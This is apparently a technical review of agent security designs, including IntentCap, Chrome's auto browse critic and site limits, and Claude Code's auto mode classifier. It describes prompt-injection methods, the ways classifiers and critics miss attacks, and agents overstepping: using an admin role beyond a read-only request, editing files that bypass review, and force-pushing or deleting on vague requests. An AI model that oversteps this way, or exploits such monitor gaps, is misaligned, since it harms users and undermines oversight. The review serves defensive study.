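Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *agent-risk*, measured this problem with a coding agent. They wanted to use existing logs to determine whether two proposed safety gates would be acceptable. Each gate would refuse risky calls and let the agent try again. The log of 7,200 episodes contained no refusals, so they couldn't judge either gate from it. They were able to judge both by restoring saved copies of the agent's environment and rerunning only the episodes that each gate would have blocked. They also found that predictions from the logs failed when the agent's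 instructions mentioned the gate.

*From Tool Connection to Execution Control* (2026) likewise warns that its replays don't estimate whether the agent would finish the task after a decision changes.

Covering every benign reference action doesn't guarantee that tasks will succeed either. *AgentPrivArena* (2026) compares scripts of what an agent should do with live runs of the same tasks. In one script, the agent finds a page with a single search, but the live agent needed three. In another task, the live agent tried to open an email with an outdated identifier and had to recover. If IntentCap's reference actions are similarly direct, live agents will propose calls that the test never covered.

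IntentCap's evaluation did not include end-to-end attacks on a running agent, or adaptive attacks, in which the attacker adjusts to the defense. AgentCap and ToolFence have been through some of these tests. In this table, InjecAgent is another benchmark of prompt injection, and AgentLAB spreads each attack across several records that the agent reads during a long task:

| Design | Test | Agent's model | Successful attacks | Change in tasks completed without attacks |
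|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentCap | AgentDojo | GPT-4o | 45.6% → 5.1% | −3.1 points |
| AgentCap | AgentDojo | GPT-5.4 | 33.2% → 0.0% | −7.2 points |
| AgentCap | InjecAgent | GPT-4o | 23.2% → 8.6% | −11.7 points |
| AgentCap | InjecAgent | GPT-5.4 | 12.0% → 0.0% | −5.9 points |
| ToolFence | AgentDojo | Qwen3-max | 21.2% → 0.0% | −2.0 points |
| ToolFence | AgentLAB | Qwen3-max | 76.3% → 29.4% | −1.3 points |

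These results make it plausible that IntentCap would also stop most simple attacks on a live agent. AgentCap's results don't show that a model can write good leases, because its designers wrote the policies themselves after reading the benchmark's tool and task descriptions. Some attacks on GPT-4o still succeeded because the policies left a sensitive argument unprotected or a source unlabelled.

The most worrying result is from AgentLAB, where more than a quarter of the attacks still succeeded. A team of AI agents had refined these attacks in advance. Li and colleagues explain that an attacker can make a harmful step look necessary for the task, so that the model reviewing new permissions approves it. A model that writes leases could make the same mistake with any field that doesn't require a matching span.

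IntentCap doesn't measure delay either. Its fixed checks are probably as quick as those of AgentCap's certificate gateway, which took less than 0.2 milliseconds each. But IntentCap also needs a model to write its leases, so its delay is likely to be closer to ToolFence's. ToolFence uses a model to write its rules and review missing permissions, and tasks took 1.63 times as long with it as without a defense (10.3 seconds instead of 6.3).

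### When the source is unclear

IntentCap labels text by its position in the conversation, so text in the user's message counts as the user's and text that a tool returns does not. This rule is simple, and it is hard to manipulate through a PDF, but it mislabels somebody else's text when the user pastes it in. If the user copies an email into the request and the email mentions acme-data/reports, the checker will find a matching span for the wrong repository.

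ToolFence failed in this way in one test, letting through 5 of 285 unauthorized actions. All 5 came from a single task in which the user's own request gave the attacker's account number as a new landlord's. Li and colleagues consider this an intrinsic limitation. Checking where a value came from can't distinguish an account the user really meant from one an attacker tricked the user into naming.

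Users may also want a document to supply the destination, as in "open the issue in the repository named on the cover of q1.pdf". A rule that requires the repository's name to appear in the request would reject this. ToolFence can tie an argument to the output of a particular tool, so it could accept a value from q1.pdf and reject the same value from another source. Anyone who can edit q1.pdf could then redirect the issue, but the user has at least chosen which document to trust.

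Values that combine several sources are harder still to handle, and IntentCap restricts them. Suppose the user asks the agent to save each table from a PDF in the folder "reports", using the table's title as the file name. The file path then combines a folder from the user with a title from the PDF. Fan and colleagues' system, PACT, gives a combined value the trust level of its least trusted part. That is safe, but it would block this harmless request if file paths must come from the user.

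Labels also have to follow a value through later steps. If the agent copies a repository name from the PDF into its notes and reads it back, the name must still count as PDF text. When Fan and colleagues turned off this tracking in a controlled test, the share of attacks blocked fell from 100% to 80%.

In a deployed system, software often has to infer these labels. PACT identified the source of a value correctly 77.4% of the time on 20 real tools. On AgentDojo, with the three strongest models tested, PACT blocked every attack. Agents using it completed 38.1% to 46.4% of tasks, compared with 46.4% to 59.8% for undefended agents. The security gain was small in absolute terms because the undefended agents already resisted 24 to 26 of the 27 attacks.

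Software may also have to infer which arguments are sensitive. IntentFlow's method missed 25.9% of the sensitive arguments in a sample from third-party tools. If a checker doesn't recognize that an argument called "project" determines where an issue goes, it may let content from a PDF set its value.

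## Chrome's browsing agent: a check on the goal and a limit on the sites

Auto browse is a Chrome feature in which Google's Gemini model clicks, types and opens pages to carry out a user's request. It works in the user's own browser, where the user may be logged in to a bank, an email account and several shops. Those logins are the agent's static permissions, and they give it far more access than any one task needs. Rules about tools also help little here. Zverev, Kim and colleagues (2026) point out in *SPIDES* that the same click tool may follow a link or delete an account. Google's design instead checks whether each action serves the user's goal and limits the sites where the agent can work.

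### A planner, a critic and two sets of sites

*Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (Parker, 2025), which Google published in December, describes the security design for Chrome's browsing agent. A planning model reads web pages and proposes each action. Before Chrome carries out the action, a separate model, the User Alignment Critic, checks whether it serves the user's stated goal. The critic receives metadata about the action but no unfiltered web content, and it can only approve or veto the action. After a veto, the planning model gets feedback and can try again, or hand control to the user if it keeps failing. The design draws partly on CaMeL, a research system from Google DeepMind.

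The limit on sites extends the same-origin policy, an older browser protection that prevents a script from one origin from reading a page from another. An origin is the combination of protocol, host name and port in a web address. An agent can get around the policy by reading a page from one origin and typing what it learned into a page from another. Parker's answer is Agent Origin Sets, which divide the origins relevant to a task into those the agent may only read and those where it may also click and type. Gating functions, which don't see untrusted web content either, decide which origins go in each set.

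If R is every origin the agent may read and W is the part of R where it may also act, the design allows data to move only like this:

```
any origin in R, or a page the user shared  →  any origin in W
```

The sets of sites define what the agent may access for the task, and the critic can only restrict the agent further. However, a gating function can add a site partway through the task. In Progent, a person could refuse such an expansion, but in Chrome a model's approval can be enough.

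### Buying a T-shirt

Suppose a user asks the agent to find a plain blue T-shirt under $25 with good reviews and buy it in medium. The agent finds a shop at shirts.example. Under the full design, these checks apply:

| Step | Check | What the check sees | Model or fixed rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open the shop | Is this a known, public address? | The address | Fixed rule |
| Open the shop | Is this a sensitive site, such as a bank? | The address | Fixed list; a match needs the user's confirmation |
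| Open the shop | Is the site relevant to the task? | The task and the site, but no page content | Model |
| Read the reviews | Does the page contain an injection? | The page | Model |
| Add a shirt to the cart | May the agent act on this site? | The site's origin | Fixed rule, using a set that a model helped choose |
| Add a shirt to the cart | Does the action serve the goal? | The goal and metadata about the action | Model (the critic) |
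| Reach the payment page | Is this a purchase or another sensitive action? | The step the agent is about to take | Both kinds; the user then approves or takes over |

The rule about public URLs applies to URLs that the model writes itself. A URL can carry data, so a hijacked agent could leak the user's street address by opening a link that contained it.

Suppose one review contains a hidden instruction to send the user's street address to another website. Google trains Gemini to resist such text and uses a technique that steers the model towards following the user's instructions over the page's. The injection classifier, which runs alongside the planner, can block actions based on a page it has flagged, but Parker acknowledges that it can't flag everything. The critic isn't involved yet, because the agent has only read the review.

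If the review leads the planner to propose opening the attacker's site, the relevance check compares that site with the request for a T-shirt. The check doesn't receive the review as input, so the review's argument can't directly affect it. If the planner ignores the review and clicks "Add to cart", the current site is already in the writable set and the critic should approve.

Parker writes that at the payment page, the agent "will try to pause" and then either ask permission or leave the last step to the user. The pause isn't guaranteed, because the software first has to recognize that a click will complete a purchase. The agent also needs the user's confirmation to sign in with a password stored in Chrome, and the model has no direct access to the password. If the shop sends customers to another company's site to pay, that site has to pass the relevance check too.

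### What the critic gives up

Hiding the page protects the critic because the critic never reads the review. Claude Code's auto mode similarly hides tool results from its classifier. But the planner has read the review, and it writes the proposal that the critic judges. Parker claims only that the critic can't be poisoned "directly from the web". If the metadata includes text that the agent proposes to type, a hijacked planner could use that text to pass the attacker's words to the critic.

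The critic's judgment therefore depends heavily on what the metadata contains, and Parker doesn't list the fields. If the metadata records only a click on "Add to cart" at shirts.example, the click fits the request whether the shirt costs $22 or $60, and whether or not the page has a ticked box for a monthly subscription. Adding the product's name and price would help the critic catch both problems, but those details come from the shop's page, so web content would reach the critic again. A numeric price field seems a reasonable compromise, because it gives an attacker much less room to manipulate the critic than a free-text description does.

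Missing context can also lead the critic to veto good actions. A shop might ask for a delivery country before it shows any sizes, and without the page the critic can't easily tell why buying a T-shirt involves clicking "Belgium". Parker argues that the critic needs less context because its job is simpler than the planner's. That is true for obvious hijacks, such as a transfer from the user's bank account, but less so for a click whose meaning depends on the page.

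*When Actions Go Off-Task* (2026) does the opposite and gives its checker the user's instruction, the history and the current page or screen. An action counts as aligned if it serves that instruction, causes no unauthorized or undesired consequences, and can reasonably be seen as contributing to the task. Access to the page makes the checker more likely to detect the subscription box, but also exposes it to the malicious review.

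Google made a different choice in another product, an agent that runs in its cloud. Google's *How Gemini’s defense-in-depth approach works* describes a safety model that compares the original request, the steps so far and the exact details of the proposed action. The exact details help with the $60 shirt, but they may include text from a web page.

Some evidence suggests that a model can work with much less of the page than it usually gets. *What It Is, Not What It Says* (Iqbal, 2026) tested INTACT, a system whose planner decides what to do with each element of a page, such as a button or a paragraph, without seeing the text of any other element. The restriction disrupted 3.7% of tasks. Only 12.8% of injected attacks got through the planner, compared with 73.1% for a conventional planner, and those that did could at most lead to a request for the user's consent. But INTACT's planner still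 reads the element it is deciding about, which Chrome's critic may not, so restricting the critic could disrupt more tasks.

### Leaks between sites and misuse within one

If the user's bank is in neither set, a hijacked shopping agent can't read the balance or make a transfer. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Same-Origin Policy for Agentic Browsers*, show why such a limit is needed. They tested five agentic browsers, not including Chrome. In the tests, the agent handled private information on one page and then visited another page containing an injection. OpenAI's ChatGPT Atlas leaked the information in 99 of 150 runs.

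Leaks also happened without an attacker. In one test, a page contained a frame (an embedded page) from another site containing private data, and the user asked the agent to write a summary of the whole page in a text box. BrowserOS, the browser tested, copied the private data into the box every time. Chrome's full design would prevent this if the frame's origin was irrelevant to the task, because the model would never see the frame.

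The sets don't stop every leak between sites. If the shopping task includes finding a discount code in the user's email, the agent must be able to read the email site and write to the shop. The sets then allow it to copy any email it has read into a form at the shop, and only the other layers can stop it.

They do even less about misuse within a single site. Zverev and colleagues note that one origin can serve the shop's own text, customers' reviews and a user's private account details. If the malicious review leads the agent to post the user's street address as a public review, the data never leaves shirts.example, and the agent needs write access to that site to buy the shirt. To prevent the post, the critic would have to detect that posting a review isn't part of buying a shirt, or the agent would have to ask for confirmation before publishing anything.

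Zverev and colleagues tested SOPGuard, a defense that asks the user before an agent moves data from one origin to another. They assumed the worst case, in which the attacker controls the model's output once the model has read untrusted text. Across five models, 53.2% to 73.2% of attacks still succeeded. SOPGuard has no equivalent of the critic, so these results don't predict Chrome's failure rate, but they suggest that a limit between sites leaves many attacks for the critic and the confirmations to stop.

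Their own system, SPIDES, stopped every attack by labelling the parts of each page separately. On the shop's page, the agent would see the price but only a placeholder for the review. A second model with no tools could read the review and answer questions about it, but its answers would also be hidden from the agent behind placeholders. Agents using SPIDES completed 67.1% to 86.1% of legitimate tasks. However, the shop's owner has to add the labels, because the browser can't tell which text came from customers.

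Ads cause a related problem. Chrome can hide an ad that sits in its own frame, but another company's script can write an ad into the shop's page, where it counts as the shop's content. Iqbal found that browsers' standard method attributed 58.7% of third-party elements on 1,270 real pages to the site.

### What Google has deployed

Google's first version tracked only the writable set, so it limited where the agent could act but didn't separately limit what it could read. In *Agentic Browsers and the Same-Origin Policy*, Roesner and Kohlbrenner (2026) tested Chrome in late January and early February 2026, as auto browse was reaching users. They found that Gemini read frames from other origins but read other tabs only with the user's permission.

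Google rolled out the agent quickly. In mid-January, Bawa (2026) wrote in *Q4 2025 Summary from Chrome Security* that Google had not yet released it to preview users. By April, according to Bawa's *Q1 2026 Summary from Chrome Security*, auto browse had launched and the team was tuning its defenses based on real use. In October, Kanchwala (2026) reported in *Gemini Can Now Browse For You, But Should You Let It?* that Google had enabled auto browse for paying subscribers in India.

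It is less clear whether Chrome now enforces both sets. In *Future Mode Part 2*, Berschadski (2026) describes the critic as part of auto browse and writes that Google is limiting the agent to origins "strictly relevant to the immediate task". The August post doesn't mention a separate read-only set.

The public code of Chromium (2025), the open-source project on which Google builds Chrome, gives more detail about opening new sites. The code first checks an employer's policy and other fixed lists, which can allow or block a site outright. Otherwise, moving to another page on the same origin needs no further check. For a different origin, the code checks the list of sensitive sites and, by default, prompts the user if the site is on it. The agent can return to origins the code has already approved. If the origin is new and not sensitive, the code can request a verdict from a server, which appears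 to be where the relevance check fits.

That last check is off by default in Chromium, so the agent can open a new site that isn't on a sensitive or blocked list. Another default lets a tool request implicitly add an origin to the approved ones. Users may have different settings, because Google can change such defaults remotely. Chromium's comments also describe a "dark launch" mode, in which the browser requests a verdict from the server but only logs it. Before turning the check on, Google could use such logs to estimate how many legitimate visits it would block.

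### Outside tests and the missing measurement

Outside researchers Roesner and Kohlbrenner tested the browser as a whole. When they asked Gemini to do what a web page instructed, it refused. They found no injection that worked on Chrome, but they weren't trying to develop sophisticated ones. They concluded that if one did work, an attacker could use the agent to steal data from other sites or take actions there. They also found it unclear how Chrome decides which sites are relevant.

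A stronger attack came in August, when the security company Zenity presented tests of five AI browsing products at the Black Hat conference. SC Media's *Agentic anarchy* reports that Chrome did best. Zenity couldn't get Gemini to tamper with local files and got it to open a malicious address only with difficulty. But Zenity did make Gemini delete servers from an Amazon Web Services account. The critic and the confirmation step are both meant to prevent such actions, and the outcome alone doesn't show why neither did. Google patched all the flaws that Zenity reported.

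Some attacks bypass the web page. ITPro's *Flaw in Chrome's Gemini Live gave attackers access to user cameras* describes a flaw, fixed in January, that let malicious browser extensions take over Chrome's Gemini panel. *BragJack Shows How Malicious Extensions Can Hijack AI Browser Agents* (Ofonagoro, 2026) reported in September that extensions could manipulate the agents in Chrome and several other browsers. The fixed rules can also have bugs. Google's *Stable Channel Update for Desktop* (2026) lists a high-severity flaw in how a component called Actor, which is also the name Chromium's code uses for the browsing agent, checked untrusted input.

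No published measurement shows how much protection each of Chrome's layers adds. According to Google's *Mirror Dimension for Agents*, Google tests auto browse on thousands of simulated sites, where engineers can plant injections in text, images and other parts of a page. Parker says the team tracks attack success rates but gives no figures.

An overall success rate wouldn't be enough to judge the critic. For an attack that has to get past the planner, the critic and the remaining checks, the chance of harm is:

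```
P(harm) = P(planner is hijacked)
        × P(critic approves, given a hijacked planner)
        × P(remaining checks fail, given both of the above)
```

If the planner resists 99 of 100 attacks, a test of the whole browser sends the critic only one bad proposal. Testers could instead force the planner to propose the attacker's action, much as Zverev and colleagues did, and count how often the critic approves it. They would also need legitimate tasks to measure how often the critic vetoes good actions. Repeating both tests after giving the same critic the page content would show whether hiding the page is worth the lost context.

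Testers could check the site limits by running the same tasks with no sets, with the writable set alone and with both sets. Zverev and colleagues' benchmark would be a good model. It has 56 attacks and 56 legitimate tasks, and 22 of the legitimate tasks require moving data between sites, so a browser that blocked all such transfers would score badly. Testers would need to count attacks within one site separately, because the sets would probably stop almost none of them.

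These tests would also have to look real to the agent. *WARP* measured how browser agents behave when they suspect they are being tested, using six leading models and four benchmarks. On one benchmark, telling the models that they were being evaluated lowered the attack success rate by 10.9 percentage points. Google's synthetic sites appear under real web addresses partly for this reason.

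## Claude Code's auto mode: a classifier that judges what the user authorized

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, edits files and runs shell commands (typed instructions to the operating system) on a developer's computer. It uses the developer's credentials, so its static permissions may let it delete a colleague's work or restart a production server. In auto mode, a separate model called the classifier, similar in role to Chrome's critic, decides whether the user authorized each risky action.

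The classifier replaces a person clicking "approve". Claude Code originally asked for approval before it edited a file or ran a command, and Anthropic reported in March 2026 that users accepted 93% of these prompts. By August they accepted 97%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most prompts concern safe commands, so even careful users would approve most of them. But users rejected 39% of the plans Claude showed them before starting work, which suggests that they read plans more closely than prompts. Anthropic calls the habit of clicking through prompts approval fatigue. By June, 62% of users had either used a mode that skips permission checks or told Claude Code to stop asking about shell commands. For them, a classifier that misses some dangerous actions is still an improvement.

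### Three routes for a tool call

Suppose a developer types "Clean up the PR". A PR, or pull request, is a proposed set of code changes that colleagues review before the project adopts them. Claude might read the changed files, tidy two of them, run the tests and then force-push the result. A force-push overwrites the branch's history on the server and can destroy a colleague's work. In auto mode, these steps take different routes:

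| Step | Type of call | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Read the changed files | Read-only | Runs without review |
| Tidy two files | Edit inside the project | Runs without review |
| Run the tests | Shell command | The classifier should allow it |
| Force-push the branch | Shell command | The classifier should block it |

The classifier reviews shell commands, web requests, calls to external services and changes to files outside the project. Anthropic exempts edits inside the project because each review takes time and developers can inspect and undo those edits with version control.

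Auto mode applies the user's own permission rules before the classifier. According to Anthropic's current documentation, a matching rule settles the call immediately, with a few exceptions. A "deny" rule therefore blocks a call even if the classifier would have allowed it, as joint access control requires. But a call that matches an "allow" rule skips the classifier, so nothing checks it against the task. Auto mode suspends "allow" rules broad enough to permit arbitrary code, such as one that allows any Python command. Narrower rules stay in force, and Anthropic warns that they can let through a destructive argument that the rule's author didn't anticipate. An optional setting sends almost every shell command to the classifier instead.

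The classifier works in two stages. The first gives a one-word answer and has instructions to block if in doubt. An action runs unless the first stage flags it, in which case the second stage rereads the same material and reasons step by step before deciding. Most actions pass the first stage, so the slower second stage runs only occasionally.

When the classifier blocks an action, Claude receives the reason and can try a safer approach. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user.

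### Why the classifier doesn't read everything

The classifier in the March design reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations and tool results from the classifier's input.

Auto mode removes the agent's explanations from the classifier's input because they could persuade it to make a bad decision. For example, an agent about to force-push might write that the user had implicitly approved it earlier, and the classifier might believe it. This also removes honest explanations, such as a note that nobody else has worked on the branch. And without the agent's reasoning, the classifier can't catch an agent whose actions look harmless but whose reasoning reveals a harmful plan. Anthropic regards monitoring that reasoning as a separate, complementary defense.

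Removing tool results protects the classifier from prompt injection, much as hiding the page protects Chrome's critic. If a file tells Claude to send the project's passwords to an outside address, the classifier never reads that file. It usually doesn't need to, because sending passwords to a stranger doesn't fit the user's request, whatever prompted it. The classifier can also catch some overeager actions. When someone at Anthropic asked for read-only access to billing data, Claude tried to use a role with full administrative control. The classifier blocked the action because the mismatch was clear from the request and the tool call alone.

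Without tool results, however, the classifier often can't tell where a value came from. Suppose a user says "cancel my job" and Claude proposes to cancel job abc123. Claude may have found that ID in a list of the user's jobs, picked the job with the most similar name, or made the ID up. The classifier receives the same tool call in all three cases.

When Anthropic added the agent's explanations and tool results to the input, the classifier got worse at catching overeager actions, perhaps because a longer transcript is harder to read and gives the agent more room to influence the decision. With tool calls alone, the classifier missed the fewest dangerous actions, but it also blocked actions that users had plainly asked for.

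Claude Code now gives the classifier some facts it would otherwise lack. Before a command that could discard unsaved work, Claude Code checks the state of the project's files and passes the result to the classifier. This is safer than relying on the agent's description because the result comes directly from the software. If a delete command refers to a folder only through a variable, and the classifier can't tell which folder that is, the classifier blocks the command until Claude writes out the path or the user names the folder. The classifier also reads CLAUDE.md, a file of standing instructions for the project.

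None of this stops the agent itself from reading hostile text. A separate program scans tool results for signs of prompt injection and adds a warning before Claude reads them.

### Work that one agent gives to another

Claude Code can give part of a task to a subagent, a second agent that works on its own and reports back. The subagent receives its instructions where a user's message would normally be. If a user says "Clean up the PR" and Claude tells a subagent to delete every old branch on the server, a classifier that checked only the subagent would treat the deletion as the user's order.

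The classifier therefore reviews the instructions before the subagent starts, while it can still compare them with what the user wrote. Each of the subagent's actions then goes through the usual routes. When the subagent finishes, the classifier reviews its work and report, because something the subagent read may have hijacked it partway. The classifier can only attach a warning to the report, which the main agent still reads, and can't undo any damage the subagent has done.

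### Error rates in March

Anthropic tested the classifier on three sets of actions:

| Test | Error | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic employees | Harmless calls blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 real overeager actions | Dangerous actions let through | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data | Dangerous actions let through | 1.8% | 5.7% |

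The second stage makes auto mode usable, because without it about one harmless call in twelve would fail. But in both tests of dangerous actions, well over half of the misses were actions that the first stage flagged and the second stage released.

At March's error rate of 0.4%, a session with 26 harmless calls would have about a 10% chance of at least one mistaken block. At Gusto, a company that uses auto mode, about 10% of sessions include at least one block. Anthropic cites this as evidence that the classifier "is doing real work", but mistaken blocks alone could produce that figure, so it is weak evidence of how many dangerous actions the classifier stopped.

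Anthropic calls the 17% "the honest number" because it comes from real attempts to go beyond what users had authorized. But it is based on only 52 actions, 9 of which make up the 17%, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. The figure may also be too low for two reasons. The 52 actions came from sessions in which an employee refused the action or someone flagged it later, so any overreach that nobody noticed is missing. Anthropic also used these actions to tune the first stage and to compare different inputs for the classifier, which tends to make the final result look better than it is.

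### How a vague request becomes consent

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier correctly identified the danger but wrongly judged that the user had authorized the action. For example, it identified that a force-push can destroy work, but treated a developer's request to "clean up the PR" as permission for one. The request concerned that branch, and force-pushing is one way to tidy its history, but the developer never mentioned overwriting anything. In other cases, the classifier treated approval of one action as approval of a similar one later.

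Anthropic writes that the classifier finds "approval-shaped evidence" without checking whether the consent covers the damage the action could do. The company tried to fix this by changing the classifier's instructions, but every change did more harm than good.

Users want agents to fill in some details, such as which stray spaces to delete in a cleanup. But auto mode encourages Claude to keep working instead of asking clarifying questions, so the developer may never get to supply the details that matter.

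Anthropic acknowledged in its launch post, *Auto mode for Claude Code*, that risky actions may get through when the user's intent is ambiguous. Its current documentation sets a stricter standard for consent. To clear most blocks, the user has to name both the action and the detail that makes it dangerous. "You can force-push" is not enough, because it doesn't specify a branch. Each approval covers only one action unless the user makes it a standing permission.

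This standard would settle the "Clean up the PR" case, but only if the model applies it correctly. The March classifier already had instructions not to treat a vague request as permission, and Anthropic hasn't published an error rate for the newer wording.

*Ajar* (2026) tested auto mode by having Claude propose particular tool calls and recording the verdicts. Auto mode allowed every call that the user's own message instructed Claude to make, which is some outside evidence that the classifier gives the user's words great weight. An authorization check should allow calls the user really requested. But if a user pastes in somebody else's instructions, the classifier may treat those as the user's request too, much as IntentCap would accept a repository name from a pasted email.

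Users can also state limits, such as "don't push until I've reviewed this". The classifier then blocks pushes that it would normally allow, even if Claude decides that the review is complete. However, Claude Code shortens long conversations to save space, which can remove the message that stated the limit. Anthropic recommends a "deny" rule for anything that needs a firm guarantee.

### Rules about data and destinations

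In August 2026, Anthropic described new rules that depend on what data an action involves and where that data would go. For example, pushing code to a public repository could expose it to everyone, even though pushing it to the team's private repository may be routine.

The rules vary by type of data. Claude may put confidential design notes in the team's private repository, but the classifier should block it from putting them in a public repository unless they belong to that project. The rules are stricter for passwords and personal data, which aren't acceptable in a repository just because it's private.

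For some files, such as login keys, browser profiles and exports of user data, a valid approval has to name both the data and the destination. Suppose the developer says "Add the failing records to the PR", and the records are in an export of customer data. Under the documented rule, this isn't enough to let Claude copy them, because the developer hasn't named the export. "Copy the failing records from customers.csv into this PR" names both. Such an approval is close to a grant, since it covers a specific action on specific data.

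Companies can add their own list of sensitive places, such as a database of medical records, and specify who may receive the data in each. They write these entries in ordinary language, which is easy to do, but the classifier then has to interpret them.

Anthropic's default rules include a "hard deny" on data exfiltration, meaning sending code or secrets somewhere external. No request or exception can override it in auto mode, so the user has to leave auto mode or run the command personally. Force-pushing is a "soft deny", which the user can override by specifically requesting it.

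The classifier lacks some of the information it needs to apply the rules. Anthropic's August post describes a check on whether a destination is public, private or trusted, but according to the documentation, the classifier treats a repository as private unless its address or something else the classifier can read indicates that it is public. When Claude Code itself sends requests to the classifier, the classifier can't read the output of a command that looks up the repository's status. Confidential notes could therefore end up in a public repository that the classifier treats as private.

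The classifier also doesn't receive a record of which files Claude opened with its read-only tools. If Claude reads a confidential plan and summarizes it in the description of a public PR, the classifier can block the PR because the summary looks sensitive, but not because of where it came from.

### A controlled study and three other tests

On August 14, Anthropic made auto mode the default for new sessions on most individual and team plans. It based the decision on evidence that auto mode was at least as safe as an average user clicking through prompts.

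In the largest experiment, 1,053 paid professional testers worked with Claude Code on a project that was not their own. They knew someone was evaluating them, but not what the evaluation measured. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Approving it did nothing harmful. Anthropic then checked whether auto mode would have blocked the same commands. Its published totals give this breakdown:

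| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester rejected | 137 | 6 | 143 (13.6%) |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 (86.4%) |
| Total | 937 (89%) | 116 (11%) | 1,053 |

Requiring approval from both the classifier and a tester would have stopped only six more commands than the classifier alone. The study also gives direct evidence of approval fatigue. Testers caught about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session but about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's results stayed the same.

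Developers protecting their own work might do better than the testers, who had nothing at stake, but the gap is so large that auto mode very probably does better at this task than people who click through prompts out of habit. The comparison doesn't include how often auto mode or the testers rejected harmless commands.

A clearly dangerous command tests whether the reviewer recognizes danger, because there is no vague request that might justify it. With "Clean up the PR", the classifier recognizes the danger but wrongly concludes that the user authorized the force-push. A classifier that spotted every dangerous command but accepted any loosely related request as permission could score 100% in this study and still allow the force-push. The 89% therefore can't replace the March figure for overeager actions.

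Anthropic's second comparison bears more directly on consent. It used real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, from accounts that had agreed to this use of their data. A model rated how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a production database, occurred in 6.3% of flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with auto mode.

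This comparison has three weaknesses. Users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have done different work. The model that rated the sessions also had to judge what users had asked for, the same task that is difficult for the classifier. Finally, the percentages are shares of flagged sessions, not of all sessions, and Anthropic didn't publish the flagging rates. If the safety systems flagged 1 in 1,000 manual sessions and 3 in 1,000 auto mode sessions, serious unrequested harm would occur in 6.3 of every 100,000 manual sessions and 7.2 of every 100,000 auto mode sessions, which would reverse the ranking.

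Apollo Research, an AI safety company, tested the classifier by inserting synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions. It gave Anthropic some of the successful attacks, and Anthropic improved the classifier, mainly by giving it more information about repositories and data. Apollo then tested the new version on a second set of attacks that Anthropic had never had access to. The new version caught about half of the attacks that the old one had missed, and it missed about 2% of those the old one had caught.

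That is good evidence that the improvement goes beyond the attacks Apollo shared. The overall miss rate fell from 12% to 7%, but this figure combines the new attacks with ones Anthropic had used to make its improvements. Anthropic also didn't report whether the new version blocks more legitimate actions.

Trajectory Labs, another outside company, tested auto mode against prompt injection. It ran 72 scenarios ten times each on three Claude models, and none of the attacks succeeded. Simon Willison wrote in response that he "would love to believe" Anthropic had solved the problem, because he had been expecting a disaster involving coding agents in 2026.

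The result is very little evidence of how well the classifier works, because the latest Claude models resisted almost all the attacks without it. With permission checks turned off and no other safeguards, only 0.09% of the attacks succeeded, which is 2 in 2,160 attempts if that average covers the same three models. The attacks were also fixed in advance, and Trajectory Labs had developed them against an older Claude model. With only 72 different scenarios, the true success rate of similar attacks could plausibly be as high as about 4%.

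### An independent test of ambiguous requests

In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) tested auto mode on actions that are acceptable only when they affect the items the user meant, which tests of clearly dangerous commands don't cover. They gave Claude Code 128 requests to delete old branches, cancel computing jobs, restart faulty services or delete stored files. Each simulated environment contained items the user wanted to change and similar ones the agent had to leave alone. For example, "cancel my stale job for ticket 4812" authorized the agent to cancel job-dev-4812-a but not job-dev-4812-s.

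The requests varied in how explicit they were, how many items they covered and whether they concerned a test or production system. A rule fixed in advance determined which items each request authorized, much as Qu and colleagues write down the authorized actions for their benchmark. Claude attempted 253 actions that changed something, and another Claude model compared each one with the rule. A person checked 50 of these judgments and agreed with 44.

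The study differs from Anthropic's March tests in almost every respect:

| | Anthropic | Ji and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Source | Real work by Anthropic employees | Simulated tasks |
| Unauthorized actions | 52 that somebody noticed | All 142 that the agent attempted |
| Unauthorized actions let through | 17% | 81% overall; 70% of those the classifier reviewed |
| Legitimate actions blocked | 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary calls | 20% overall; 32% of those the classifier reviewed |

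Ji and colleagues stress that their 81% figure doesn't contradict Anthropic's 17%. They deliberately filled their tests with borderline requests, which are presumably much rarer in ordinary work. Their figures describe how auto mode handles the hardest requests, so they can't be used to estimate how often it fails in normal use.

Part of the 81% comes from actions that the classifier never reviewed. When Claude couldn't find the command for cancelling a job or deleting a stored file, it sometimes edited the project file that listed the jobs or stored files. Auto mode allows such edits without review, and 51 of the 142 unauthorized actions got through this way. The simulation probably exaggerates the problem, because editing a list wouldn't cancel a job on most real systems. But some companies control their servers through project files, and editing those files can have serious effects.

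The classifier also allowed 64 of the 91 unauthorized actions it did review (70%). Nearly half of those misses came from the task of deleting stored files, but even without that task it allowed 35 of 56 (63%).

Vague wording made no clear difference to how often auto mode missed unauthorized actions. It missed 81% when the request was most explicit, 73% at one of the levels in between, and 88% when the request was vaguest. If mistaking vague requests for consent were the only cause, auto mode should have missed clearly fewer actions when requests were explicit. Ji and colleagues draw no conclusion from this comparison, which also includes the file edits that the classifier never reviewed.

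Another likely reason is that the classifier lacked the necessary information. Checking whether a user owns a particular job may require the list of jobs, which is a tool result that auto mode removes. Ji and colleagues argue that the classifier can't really verify authorization without information about the environment. Unlike Anthropic's typical miss, where the classifier had the user's words but misread them, this error may have come from missing information, which a more capable model wouldn't fix.

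The classifier also relied on rough signs of danger. It was more likely to stop a command that affected many items than one that targeted a single wrong item, although differences between the tasks explain part of this. It blocked 9% of legitimate actions on test systems and 35% on production systems, but its miss rate was only somewhat lower on production systems, at 75% compared with 88%. Some of the mistaken blocks were repeats because Claude retried commands the classifier had already refused.

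Claude completed 42 of the 128 tasks safely in auto mode and 38 with permission checks turned off. Ji and colleagues ran each task only once in each mode, so the four-task difference could easily be due to chance.

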